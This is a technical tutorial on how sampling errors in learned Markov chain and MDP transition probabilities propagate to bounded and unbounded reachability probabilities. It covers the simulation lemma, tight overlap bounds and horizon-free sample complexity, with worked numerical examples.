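# How small errors in estimated transition probabilities change long-horizon reachability probabilities

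## Reachability probabilities and the errors in a learned Markov model

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to do something, such as crash, deadlock or finish its task. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and marks some states as the target. A program called a model checker then computes the reachability probability, which is the chance that a run of the system ever enters a target state.

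The accuracy of a computed reachability probability depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities used to calculate it. In most published case studies, these came from theory, as with a fair coin toss in a randomized algorithm. Su and Rosenblum (2013) pointed out in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* that in realistic systems, probabilities such as how often a network loses a message have to be measured, and the measurements are slightly off. The question is how much these errors change the reachability probability.

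A small error in the transition probabilities sometimes changes a reachability probability a lot. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, analyses a children's board game called Orchard, in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best play wins with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face may differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, this probability can be anything from 0.43 to 0.80. In other models an error of that size hardly matters, and a short piece of algebra shows why.

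### Chains, controllers and targets

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Take a delivery drone with three states: flying, crashed and landed. In each minute of flight it keeps flying with probability 0.90, crashes with probability 0.02 and lands with probability 0.08. Crashed and landed are absorbing states, meaning that the drone never leaves them. Let "crashed" be the target. (If a target isn't absorbing, the modeller can make it so without changing the answer, since only the first entry counts.)

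The unbounded reachability probability is the chance that the drone ever crashes, and the bounded probability is the chance that it crashes within a horizon of H steps. For this drone, the unbounded probability is 0.2 and the ten-step probability is 0.13.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a controller that picks an action at each step, and that action determines the transition probabilities. Suppose the drone can also fly fast, and that in each fast minute it keeps flying with probability 0.80, crashes with probability 0.03 and lands with probability 0.17. A fast minute is more dangerous than a slow one, but the flight is shorter, so the chance of ever crashing falls to 0.15. Over a bounded horizon, the safest choice depends on the time left. The drone should fly fast when eight or more minutes remain and slowly for the last seven, because it will probably still be flying when the horizon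 ends.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, so most of what follows concerns chains.

### The equations for reachability

A drone now flying slowly has some probability x of ever crashing. A minute later, it has crashed with probability 0.02, landed and is safe for good with probability 0.08, or is still flying slowly with probability 0.9, in which case its probability of ever crashing is again x. So x = 0.9x + 0.02, which gives x = 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

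With more states the equation has the same form:

x = Qx + b

A state is undecided if it is outside the target but the chain can still reach the target from it. The vector x lists the reachability probability of each undecided state. The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving from one undecided state to another, and the vector b holds each undecided state's probability of hitting the target in one step.

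The modeller must first assign the value 0 to every state that can never reach the target. Otherwise the equation for "landed" would be x = x, which every number solves. Once these values are set, the system has exactly one solution, by a standard theorem restated in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025).

Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns the solution into a series:

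x = b + Qb + Q²b + Q³b + …

The nth term is the chance of reaching the target at step n, and the first H terms add up to the bounded answer. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) builds on this split with an algorithm that computes the chance of reaching the target within k steps and puts upper and lower limits on the chance of reaching it later. For the drone, the first ten terms add up to 0.13 and the later ones to 0.07.

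### Expected visits

The same series can be written as (I + Q + Q² + …)b, where I is the identity matrix, and the sum in brackets equals (I − Q)⁻¹. The entry of Qᵏ in row i and column j is the probability that a chain started in state i is in state j after k steps. The same entry of (I − Q)⁻¹ is the sum of these probabilities over all k, which is the expected number of visits to j, counting the start as a visit.

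The sum is finite because every undecided state has a path out of the undecided region. Over a long enough block of steps, the chain therefore leaves with at least some fixed positive probability, so the probability of still being undecided shrinks geometrically from block to block. For the drone, the inverse is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the drone spends ten minutes in the air on average.

One undecided state doesn't show much of the matrix. A worked example in Statistics LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* has a man wandering along a street with corners numbered 0 to 4. His home is at corner 0 and a bar is at corner 4, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. At the three corners in between he steps left or right with equal probability. The inverse is

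| Start | Visits to corner 1 | Visits to corner 2 | Visits to corner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Corner 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Corner 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

Starting from corner 2, he visits corner 3 once on average. On each visit he steps into the bar with probability 1/2, and he cannot enter it directly from any other corner. His chance of ending up in the bar is therefore 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

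### Estimating the probabilities by counting

The usual way to learn a transition probability is to observe the system leave a state n times, count how often it moves to a given next state, and divide that count by n. If 15 of 1,000 observed minutes of flight end in a crash, the estimate is 0.015. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2019) builds its learned MDP this way, with the same number of samples for every state-action pair.

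If the n observations are independent, the estimate of a probability p has a standard error of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000 this is 0.0044, so counting 15 crashes when 20 are expected is within normal sampling variation. Halving the standard error takes four times as much data.

A guarantee that covers every entry at once requires more data. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) derives such a guarantee from the Okamoto bound, an inequality that limits how often an observed frequency strays from the true probability. For a chain with m states, about ln(2m²/δ)/(2d²) visits to each state are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every estimated entry is within d of its true value. With three states, d = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is roughly 29,000 visits per state. The paper describes the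 bound as conservative.

Suppose the 1,000 minutes of flight give these estimates:

| Move from "flying" | True probability | Estimate | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flying | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Crash | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 25% |
| Land | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0 | 0% |

How wrong is this model? There are three reasonable ways to measure it, and they can disagree badly.

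The row error ε is the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities out of one state, taken at the state where this sum is largest. Here it is 0.01. Su and Rosenblum also measure distance this way. Many papers instead use the total variation distance, ε/2, which is the largest error in the model's probability of landing in any set of next states.

The relative error of an entry is its error divided by its true value. The same model has a relative error of 25% in its crash probability. Rare events take many observations to estimate with a small relative error, because the relative standard error is about 1/sqrt(np) for an event with probability p and n observations. A 10% error takes about a hundred occurrences of the event, which means around a hundred million observations if its probability is one in a million.

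The last measure is a yes-or-no matter. The support of a model is the set of transitions whose probability is above zero, and an error preserves the support if it neither adds nor removes a transition. With 100 minutes of flight instead of 1,000, there is a 13% chance of seeing no crash at all. Plain counting would then put the crash probability at 0, and the computed chance of ever crashing would be 0 as well. An error in the support can make an unbounded answer jump even when the row error is tiny. (A modeller can also give each transition an interval in place of a single number, the setting of *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025).)

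### The exact error identity

With the estimates in the table, the computed chance of ever crashing is 0.015/0.095 = 0.158 instead of 0.2, so a row error of 0.01 produces an error of 0.042 in the answer. *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* (2013) treats the general problem as one of numerical analysis, namely how much the solution of such a linear system changes when its coefficients are approximate.

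There is an exact formula, and deriving it takes three lines. Put a hat on everything that belongs to the learned model. The true values satisfy x = Qx + b and the learned ones satisfy x̂ = Q̂x̂ + b̂. Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract Qx̂:

x̂ − x = (Q̂ − Q)x̂ + Q(x̂ − x) + (b̂ − b)

Move the middle term to the left, which gives (I − Q)(x̂ − x) on that side, and multiply by the inverse:

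x̂ − x = (I − Q)⁻¹[(Q̂ − Q)x̂ + (b̂ − b)]

The formula is exact for errors of any size. It requires both models to have the same target, and any state that can't reach the target in the true chain must also have value 0 in the learned model. The formula holds even if the learned model is missing the crash transition altogether.

The error in the reachability probability is a sum over states. Each state contributes its expected number of visits times the sum of its one-step errors, each weighted by the probability of reaching the target from the corresponding next state. For the drone, the square bracket is 0.005 × 0.158 − 0.005 = −0.0042. Multiplying by the ten expected visits gives −0.042, which is the whole discrepancy.

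"What is at stake" is the difference between the next states' chances of reaching the target. The errors in one row add up to zero, because the true and estimated probabilities each add up to one. An error therefore only shifts probability from some next states to others, and the shift matters only if those states have different chances of reaching the target. Suppose the man on the street steps left or right with equal probability at corner 2, but the learned model has him stepping right with probability 0.55. In that model, his chance of reaching the bar is 0.775 from corner 3 and 0.275 from corner 1, so the weighted error is 0.05 × (0.775 − 0.275) = 0.025. He visits corner 2 twice on average if he starts there, so the model overestimates his chance of reaching the bar by 0.05, giving 0.55 instead of 0.5.

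The weighted error at a state is at most ε/2 times the gap between the best and worst next states, and that gap is never more than 1. The error in the answer is therefore at most ε/2 times the expected number of steps spent undecided. For the drone, this limit is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, and the true error is 0.042. Similarly, the Orchard game lasts 21 or 22 rounds on average with a fair die, so a weighted error of about 0.01 per throw is enough to lower the chance of winning from 0.63 to 0.43.

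The formula counts visits in the true chain, which nobody knows. Swapping the roles of the two models gives an equally exact version that counts visits in the learned chain but uses the true stakes, which are also unknown. Practical bounds therefore have to work around one unknown factor. Su and Rosenblum use a first-order version, which takes both the visits and the stakes from a single reference model and is accurate for small errors. With the true drone as the reference, it gives −0.040 instead of −0.042.

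Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error, know the identity as the simulation lemma. They usually state it for the total reward that a fixed policy collects, and reachability is the special case in which the only reward is 1 for entering the target. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an exact version for a finite horizon. For bounded reachability that version reads

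x̂_H − x_H = Σ Qᵏ[(Q̂ − Q)x̂_(H−1−k) + (b̂ − b)], summed over k from 0 to H − 1

where the subscript is the number of steps left. Only visits before the horizon count. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) the lemma covers rewards that lose value over time, and the difference is again a sum of one-step errors along a run of the true system. A lemma in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly goes from small errors at each state to a bound on the overall error.

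The identity also explains the advice in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems* to estimate the probabilities more finely at states that the system visits often and more coarsely elsewhere. This advice is sound but incomplete, because the effect of an error also depends on how much the reachability probability differs between the possible next states. A state visited once, where one move leads to certain failure and another to certain safety, can need more data than a state visited a hundred times where every move leads to nearly the same probability of failure.

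The effect of estimation errors depends on the system. If a system runs for a million steps before its outcome is decided, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the reachability probability. If failures are very rare, a small absolute error can make the estimated failure probability wrong by a factor of ten. In some systems, the learned model is wrong at nearly every state, but the errors have different signs and mostly cancel when summed.

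## A controller with a small unmodelled failure rate: error growth over a finite horizon

In this example, a controller has two states, working and failed, and never recovers from failure. An engineer watches it for 1,000 steps, sees no failure, and builds a model in which it works forever. The controller actually fails with probability 0.0005 per step. A test like the engineer's is not unusual, since 61% of 1,000-step runs end without a failure.

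The model has a row error of 0.001 because its probability of staying in "working" is 0.0005 too high and its probability of moving to "failed" is 0.0005 too low. The true probability of failing within H steps is 1 − 0.9995^H. In the model it is 0 for every H, so the model's error is 4.9 percentage points at 100 steps, 39.4 at 1,000 and 99.3 at 10,000.

The exact error identity explains the steady growth. The chain returns to the faulty row at every step until it fails, and each visit adds an error of the same sign, so the errors don't cancel. The two possible next states also differ as much as possible in their modelled probability of reaching the target, which is 1 for the target itself and 0 for the other state.

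In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) use a chain of the same shape to show that a rare move with probability Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ steps to affect the results. For the controller, that is about 2,000 steps.

### The simulation lemma

For larger models, the standard bound on this error is the usual form of the simulation lemma. Suppose the reward at each step of an MDP is between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward over H steps. If the learned model has the right rewards and a row error of at most ε at every state and action, then the value of any policy in the learned model is within εH(H − 1)/4 of its true value.

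Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma for E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm that learns an unknown MDP by acting in it. The lemma determines how many times E³ must try every action in a state before counting that state as "known". Their version bounds the error in each transition probability separately. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the switch to bounding the error in a whole row of transition probabilities to a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford.

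The original proof works with whole runs of the system, where the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. Kearns and Singh set aside every run that uses a very rare transition, since the total probability of these runs is small. On the remaining runs, each transition probability is large enough that a small absolute error is also a small relative error, so the product stays close to its true value.

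This was enough to show, as they intended, that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, but it demands far more accuracy than necessary. If the controller's average uptime over 1,000 steps has to be right to within 0.1, the constants in their proof require every transition probability to be right to within about 2 in 100 billion, while the bound above shows that 2 in 10,000 is enough.

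The usual modern proof is a recursion. Write V_h(s) for the true value of state s with h steps left, V̂_h(s) for its value in the learned model, and D_h for the largest gap between the two over all states. Under a fixed policy, the true values satisfy

V_h(s) = R(s) + Σ P(s,s′) V_(h−1)(s′)

where R(s) is the reward in s and the sum runs over the next states s′. The learned values satisfy the same equation with hats. Subtract the true equation from the learned one, then add and subtract Σ P̂(s,s′) V_(h−1)(s′):

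V̂_h(s) − V_h(s) = Σ [P̂(s,s′) − P(s,s′)] V_(h−1)(s′) + Σ P̂(s,s′) [V̂_(h−1)(s′) − V_(h−1)(s′)]

The sum on the far right is an average of gaps with h − 1 steps left, so its size is at most D_(h−1). The sum containing P̂ − P is the new error from the current step. The differences P̂ − P in a row add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every V_(h−1)(s′) leaves this sum unchanged. The values lie between 0 and h − 1. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than (h − 1)/2 in size, and the new error is therefore at most ε(h − 1)/2. This gives

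D_h ≤ D_(h−1) + ε(h − 1)/2

The gap is zero when no steps are left. Summing the new errors from h = 1 to H gives εH(H − 1)/4, which proves the lemma.

Lobel and Parr's finite-horizon proof covers policies that may depend on the time left, as the drone's best policy did. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that use the whole history of a run.

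### Why total reward gives H² and reachability gives H

The H² is easier to see by following the chain forwards. If both models start in the same state, each step adds at most ε/2 to the total variation distance between their state distributions, so after t steps the distance is at most tε/2. The models' expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most tε/2. Summing over t from 0 to H − 1 gives εH(H − 1)/4 again.

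If the target is absorbing, reaching it within H steps is the same as being in it after exactly H steps. The error in the reachability probability therefore depends only on the drift after H steps, and it is at most Hε/2. In the recursion, the values lie between 0 and 1, rather than between 0 and h − 1 as they do when a reward is collected at every step, so each step adds ε/2 to the bound.

The controller shows both kinds of growth. Let it earn 1 for each step that it begins in working order, so that its total reward is its uptime. The model predicts an uptime of H, and the true expected uptime is lower:

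| Steps H | Missed failure probability | Linear bound Hε/2 | Overestimate of uptime | Quadratic bound εH(H − 1)/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 5% | 2.4 steps | 2.5 steps |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 50% | 213 steps | 250 steps |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 500% | 8,013 steps | 24,998 steps |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 makes the missed failure probability about eight times larger and the missing uptime almost 90 times larger. A longer run has more chances to fail, and an early failure loses more uptime because more steps remain. The error in total reward therefore does grow quadratically, but applying the quadratic bound to a reachability probability would greatly overstate the error at long horizons.

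The linear form also appears outside verification. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and keep the best one. Running a program can take hours, so some agents have a language model predict the outcome instead. A run passes through H stages, such as preprocessing and rounds of training, and ends in a single score between 0 and 1. If the prediction for each stage is within ε/2 of the truth in total variation, the expected score is off by at most Hε/2, plus any error in scoring the final state.

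### The overlap argument

An error of 500% is impossible for a probability. Capping the bound at 1 fixes this, but the bound is already too high before it reaches 1. The recursion adds the full ε/2 at every step, even after most of the two models' probability has separated and less remains to separate.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking what the models still share. They define the overlap of two distributions as the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities over all states. From "working", the true controller stays working with probability 0.9995 and fails with probability 0.0005, while in the model these probabilities are 1 and 0. The smaller values are 0.9995 and 0, so the overlap is 0.9995. In general, two distributions whose absolute differences add up to ε have an overlap of 1 − ε/2. Each distribution consists of this shared part and a leftover part of size ε/2.

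Now start both models in the same state, with an overlap of 1. After t steps, some probability still sits on the same states in both models. From any of these states, the true row and the learned row agree on at least 1 − ε/2 of what happens next. At least that fraction of the overlap therefore survives each step, which leaves at least (1 − ε/2)^H after H steps. Two distributions with this much overlap can't differ by more than the remainder on any event, including the event of being in the target. So

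|x̂_H − x_H| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^H

For ε = 0.001 the right-hand side is 1 − 0.9995^H, which equals the controller's error. No smaller bound can hold for every pair of models with a given ε and H.

For total reward, the same argument gives a bound of H − (2/ε)(1 − (1 − ε/2)^H) in place of the quadratic one. At 1,000 steps this is 213, which is again exactly what the controller loses. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight using the same pair of chains with the roles swapped, so that the learned model has the small failure rate and the true one never fails. The bound is symmetric in the two models, so the swap doesn't change it.

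Bian and Abate (2017) had already proved the reachability bound in a verification paper, *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. Their proof covers any property that depends only on the first H steps of a run, and they used a leaking state to show that the bound is tight. (Their ε is the total variation distance, so their formula has ε in place of ε/2.) The theorem also applies to models with different states if the states can be matched so that each state in a pair reproduces the other's transitions up to a small error, a relation called approximate bisimulation. This makes it useful for replacing a huge model with a small one, as well as for models learned from data.

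Bian and Abate also interpret the error as a measure of how well an observer can distinguish the two models. If a fair coin decides which model runs for H steps, the best possible observer of the run identifies the model correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2, where d is the largest difference between the models in the probability of any observable H-step event. For the controller at 1,000 steps, d is 0.394, so even the best observer is right only about 70% of the time.

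A single run is therefore weak evidence about a property over the same horizon. To be 95% confident that the controller fails within H steps with probability at most 5%, an engineer needs about 58H steps of testing without a failure, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is about 58. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, that is about 58,000 steps.

The bound also applies to systems that can change state at any moment, such as chemical reactions. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, convert such a system into one that moves in discrete steps and then apply the step-by-step bound. The bound is still tight if only the transition probabilities are wrong. Errors in how long the system stays in each state need separate treatment.

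### The discounted bound

Reinforcement learning problems often have no fixed horizon. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

The recursion works as before. The values now lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and looking one step ahead multiplies everything by γ, so the largest gap D satisfies

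D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD

Solving for D gives the classic discounted bound, γε/(2(1 − γ)²). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in the rewards are much less serious. An error of at most ε_R in each reward adds at most ε_R/(1 − γ) to the error in the value, and here the 1 − γ is not squared. A reachability problem usually has no reward errors, because the modeller marks the target by hand.

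*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound as γεV_max/(2(1 − γ)), where V_max is the largest possible value. For ordinary rewards V_max is 1/(1 − γ), which makes the bound quadratic in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), but for discounted reachability V_max is 1 and the bound is linear.

For total discounted reward with known rewards, the overlap argument gives

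1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

Lobel and Parr explain the bound by noting that discounting by γ has the same effect on expected reward as stopping the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. A perfect controller receives a reward of 1 per step until the run stops, or 1/(1 − γ) on average. A leaking controller also stops receiving reward if it fails, so it continues each step with probability γ(1 − ε/2). The bound is the difference between their expected total rewards, and the leaking controller again attains it.

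At γ = 0.99, where no value can exceed 100, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Row error ε | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.04 | 198 | 66.4 |

With a row error of 0.04, the classic bound is almost twice the largest possible error, so it gives no information. The tight bound still rules out about a third of the range of possible errors.

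The tight bound is a clear mathematical improvement on the classic one, but its practical value is limited. The classic bound is the linear approximation to the tight one for small errors, so the two nearly agree whenever the guaranteed error is small enough to be useful. If the tight bound shows that a value could be off by 49.7 out of 100, where the classic bound gives 99, an engineer still can't rely on the model.

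### Where the bounds are loose

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes from Lobel and Parr's work that, since the bound can't be tightened, progress has to come from training the model differently. This holds for bounds that use only ε and H, but a bound that uses more information about the chain can be far smaller.

The lemma applies the largest row error in the model at every step, including steps after the outcome is settled. The learned drone model has a row error of 0.01, so over 1,000 minutes the overlap bound allows an error of 0.993 in the crash probability. The true error is 0.042, because most flights end within half an hour and errors in the "flying" row can't affect a drone that has landed.

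Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, make the same complaint about long horizons. They recommend a bound of ε/2 times the expected number of undecided steps, which also follows from the error identity, and give an example that attains it. For the drone, this bound is 0.05. An engineer who has only the learned model would use 10.5 minutes in the air instead of ten and get 0.053, which is almost as tight.

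For the leaking controller, counting undecided steps does not tighten the bound. The controller works for an average of 787 of the first 1,000 steps, and 787 × 0.0005 is 0.394, the same as the overlap bound. In the learned model, the controller works for all 1,000 steps, so the bound goes back up to 0.5.

The bounds can be loose over short horizons too. Bian and Abate test theirs on a weather model in which the chance of rain depends on humidity, a continuous quantity. They divide the humidity scale into 1,000 intervals and compute the chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The simplified model gives 0.3654, and the exact answer is 0.3658. Their bound allows an error of up to 0.003, about seven times the actual error. They say the bound is tight in general but not for every pair of states.

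A worst-case row error is also hard to obtain, because it covers states and actions that may barely appear in the data. For this situation, the 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the model's error and another for how far the policy under study differs from the policy that collected the data. Random sampling errors also tend to have smaller effects than the worst case. For example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, prove learning guarantees that barely depend on the horizon if a run's total reward is at most 1.

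### Choosing a policy in the learned model

Verifying an MDP often means computing the highest or lowest reachability probability that any policy can achieve. The lemma applies directly, because if every policy's value is off by at most B, then the highest and lowest values over all policies are also off by at most B.

Using the learned model to choose a policy is riskier, and can lose up to 2B in value. Lobel and Parr give a short argument for this bound. The best policy's value in the learned model is at most B below its true value. The planner chooses a policy whose value in the learned model is at least as high as the best policy's value there. The chosen policy's true value may be up to B below its value in the learned model, so the total loss is at most 2B.

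The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose the controller can run in two modes, and in the learned model both fail with probability 0.0005 per step. In reality, one mode never fails and the other fails with probability 0.001 per step. Both row errors are 0.001, as before. The model predicts a 4.9% chance of failure within 100 steps for each mode, which is wrong by at most 4.9 percentage points. Because the two predictions are equal, the engineer could pick the mode that fails, and the true chance of failure within 100 steps would then be 9.5% instead of zero.

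Lee and colleagues prove the same doubling for agents that choose between programs by predicted score. They add that if the best option's true score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2B, the agent picks the best option and loses nothing. A model with large errors can therefore still be good enough for choosing between two policies if one is much safer than the other.

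## A simulator sampled a fixed number of times per state: estimation errors that cancel over long runs

Suppose the engineer now has a simulator of the controller that can start in any state and return a random next state. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this a generative model.) The engineer draws n samples from each state and builds a learned model by counting how often each next state occurs. How large must n be for the learned model to estimate the probability of a property over H steps accurately?

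When a simulator samples each state n times, the errors in the estimated transition probabilities shrink like 1/√n. These random errors partly cancel over a long run, so n only has to grow in proportion to the horizon H to keep the error in the reachability probability from growing. The worst-case bound is far too pessimistic here because it multiplies the estimation errors by H. Keeping that bound fixed takes n proportional to H², so a horizon ten times longer would need a hundred times as many samples per state.

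### The controller with 100,000 samples

The controller fails with probability 0.0005 per step, so 100,000 samples contain about 50 failures, give or take 7. The standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.00007. The true probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 39.4%, but an engineer who counts 57 failures would estimate 43.5%. The standard error of the 1,000-step estimate is about 4 percentage points.

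Other failure rates give smaller errors with the same n and H:

| True failure rate | Standard error of the rate | Chance of failing within 1,000 steps | Standard error of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 9.5% | 2.9 points |
| 0.0005 | 0.00007 | 39.4% | 4.3 points |
| 0.002 | 0.00014 | 86.5% | 1.9 points |
| 0.01 | 0.00031 | 99.996% | 0.001 points |

A very reliable controller has a failure rate with a small absolute error. An unreliable one has a larger error in its rate, but it almost always fails within 1,000 steps anyway, so the error hardly matters. For a small failure rate p, the standard error of the H-step answer is approximately

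√(H/n) × √(Hp) × e^(−Hp)

The factor in the standard error that depends on p is largest at Hp = 1/2, the controller's value, where it equals 0.43. The standard error is therefore at most about 0.43√(H/n) for any failure rate, and increasing n in proportion to H keeps this bound constant.

A much smaller n would not be enough. If n were only H = 1,000, the engineer would probably see no failures and end up with the earlier model, in which the controller never fails.

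### Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals

The engineer doesn't know p and must compute an interval for it from the data, usually with Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the average of n independent samples, each between 0 and 1, is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence and n = 100,000, the half-width is 0.0043, almost nine times the failure rate itself. Multiplying by H gives an error bound of 4.3, which is vacuous because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. Computing the 1,000-step probability directly from the interval hardly helps, because failure rates between 0 and 0.0048 give probabilities between 0 and 0.99.

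The trouble is that Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, so the interval has to be wide enough for a fair coin. A coin toss has a variance of 1/4, while the controller's failures have a variance of 0.0005, which is 500 times smaller. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance. Its half-width here is 0.0002, and the 1,000-step probability then lies between 26% and 51%. (In practice the engineer also has to estimate the variance, which makes the interval a little wider.)

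To bring H times the half-width down to 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality needs 184 million samples and Bernstein's about 390,000.

### From a conjecture to no dependence on the horizon

The controller has only one row to estimate. Until recently, it was an open question whether n proportional to H is also enough for an MDP with many states, where the learner has to find a good policy.

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal pointed out that the best known sample counts barely depended on the horizon H, and asked whether the assumptions behind those counts had hidden the difficulty. Most earlier work assumed that no single step earns a reward above 1/H. Reachability breaks this assumption because a run earns its whole reward of 1 in the step that enters the target. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward of a run to 1. According to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence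 of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021), Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of runs needed would then grow polynomially with H.

Ruosong Wang and three co-authors refuted the conjecture in 2020 with an algorithm that needs an amount of data growing only like log³H. It reuses the same runs to evaluate every policy on a finite list that includes a near-optimal policy for any MDP. The list gets longer as H grows, but the amount of data needed depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. Wang's team suspected that some logarithmic dependence on H was unavoidable, but Li and colleagues proved that the amount of data need not depend on H at all.

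Li and colleagues count simulator data in batches of H samples. A batch holds as many samples as one run of the system, so learning from a simulator can be compared with learning from runs. The number of batches doesn't depend on H, but the number of samples per state still grows in proportion to H. For the controller at H = 1,000, the 100,000 samples are 100 batches.

### How the errors cancel

The proof compares the probability of a whole run in the learned model with its probability in the true model. For example, a run might leave some state 1,000 times, moving to state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each time. With n = 100,000 samples per state, the standard error of each estimate is 0.0016, so the learned model might assign probability 0.5016 to state 1 and 0.4984 to state 2.

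A typical run moves about 500 times to state 1 and about 500 times to state 2. The learned probability of the 500 moves to state 1 is too high by a factor of 4.94, and that of the 500 moves to state 2 is too low by a factor of 4.97, so their product is off by only half a percent. The errors nearly cancel because the estimated probabilities of a single move to state 1 and to state 2 must add up to 1, so if one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount.

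Real runs are rarely so even. A run with 516 moves to state 1 and 484 to state 2, a normal imbalance, has a learned probability that is 10% too high. A run that always goes to state 1 has a learned probability more than 20 times its true probability, which is only 1/2^1000.

The general calculation is short. Let p_i be the true probability of moving to next state i and d_i the error in its estimate. A run leaves the state m times and moves to state i on m·p_i + g_i of them, where g_i is the surplus over the expected number. To first order, the logarithm of the ratio between the run's learned and true probabilities is

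m Σ d_i + Σ g_i d_i / p_i

The errors in a row add up to zero, so the first sum, the only part that could grow like √H, is zero. With n proportional to H, d_i is at most of order √(p_i/H) by Bernstein's inequality, and in most runs g_i is of order √(p_i·H). The factors of √H cancel, so each term g_i d_i / p_i has constant size, as do the second-order terms. Making n a large enough multiple of H makes all of these terms as small as desired.

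The argument fails for two kinds of runs, and Li and colleagues show that both are unlikely. Some runs use a transition whose probability is far below 1/H, too small to estimate accurately from n samples. Others have an unusually large surplus g_i. All remaining runs have nearly the same probability in both models. Since the total reward in a run is at most 1, leaving out the unlikely runs changes a policy's value by at most their total probability.

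Kearns and Singh's original proof also worked with whole runs, but it required every factor in the product to be accurate, while Li and colleagues need only the product itself to be accurate. Their result also covers every policy at once, including those that depend on the time left. With S states, A actions and horizon H, there are A^(SH) such deterministic policies, so checking them one by one would have made the required number of samples depend on H again.

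### The sample counts

Let α be the acceptable loss in value. Li and colleagues draw 2²⁹S⁵A³H/α³ samples from each state-action pair, using at most 2³⁰S⁶A⁴/α³ batches in total.

For the two-state controller at H = 1,000, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples per state to guarantee that the estimated failure probability is within 0.1 of the true value, while Hoeffding's inequality combined with the worst-case linear bound requires 184 million. The theorem requires fewer samples only for horizons beyond ten billion steps. Li and colleagues say they tried to tighten only the dependence on H, and the theorem is best read as an answer to a theoretical question.

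A learner that can't choose its starting state needs even more data, because it must first reach the states it has to sample. The number of runs in the corresponding theorem is (SA)^O(S)/α⁵, which is exponential in the number of states.

Verifying one fixed policy takes far fewer samples because the total variance along a run is limited. As the true system runs, the current probability of reaching the target in the time left starts at the reachability probability x and ends at 0 or 1. Its changes at each step have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome, x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4. A long run therefore can't have many steps where this probability is likely to change a lot.

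Combining this with the error identity gives a standard error of at most √(Hx(1 − x)/n) for small errors, however many states there are. With H = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points for any Markov chain.

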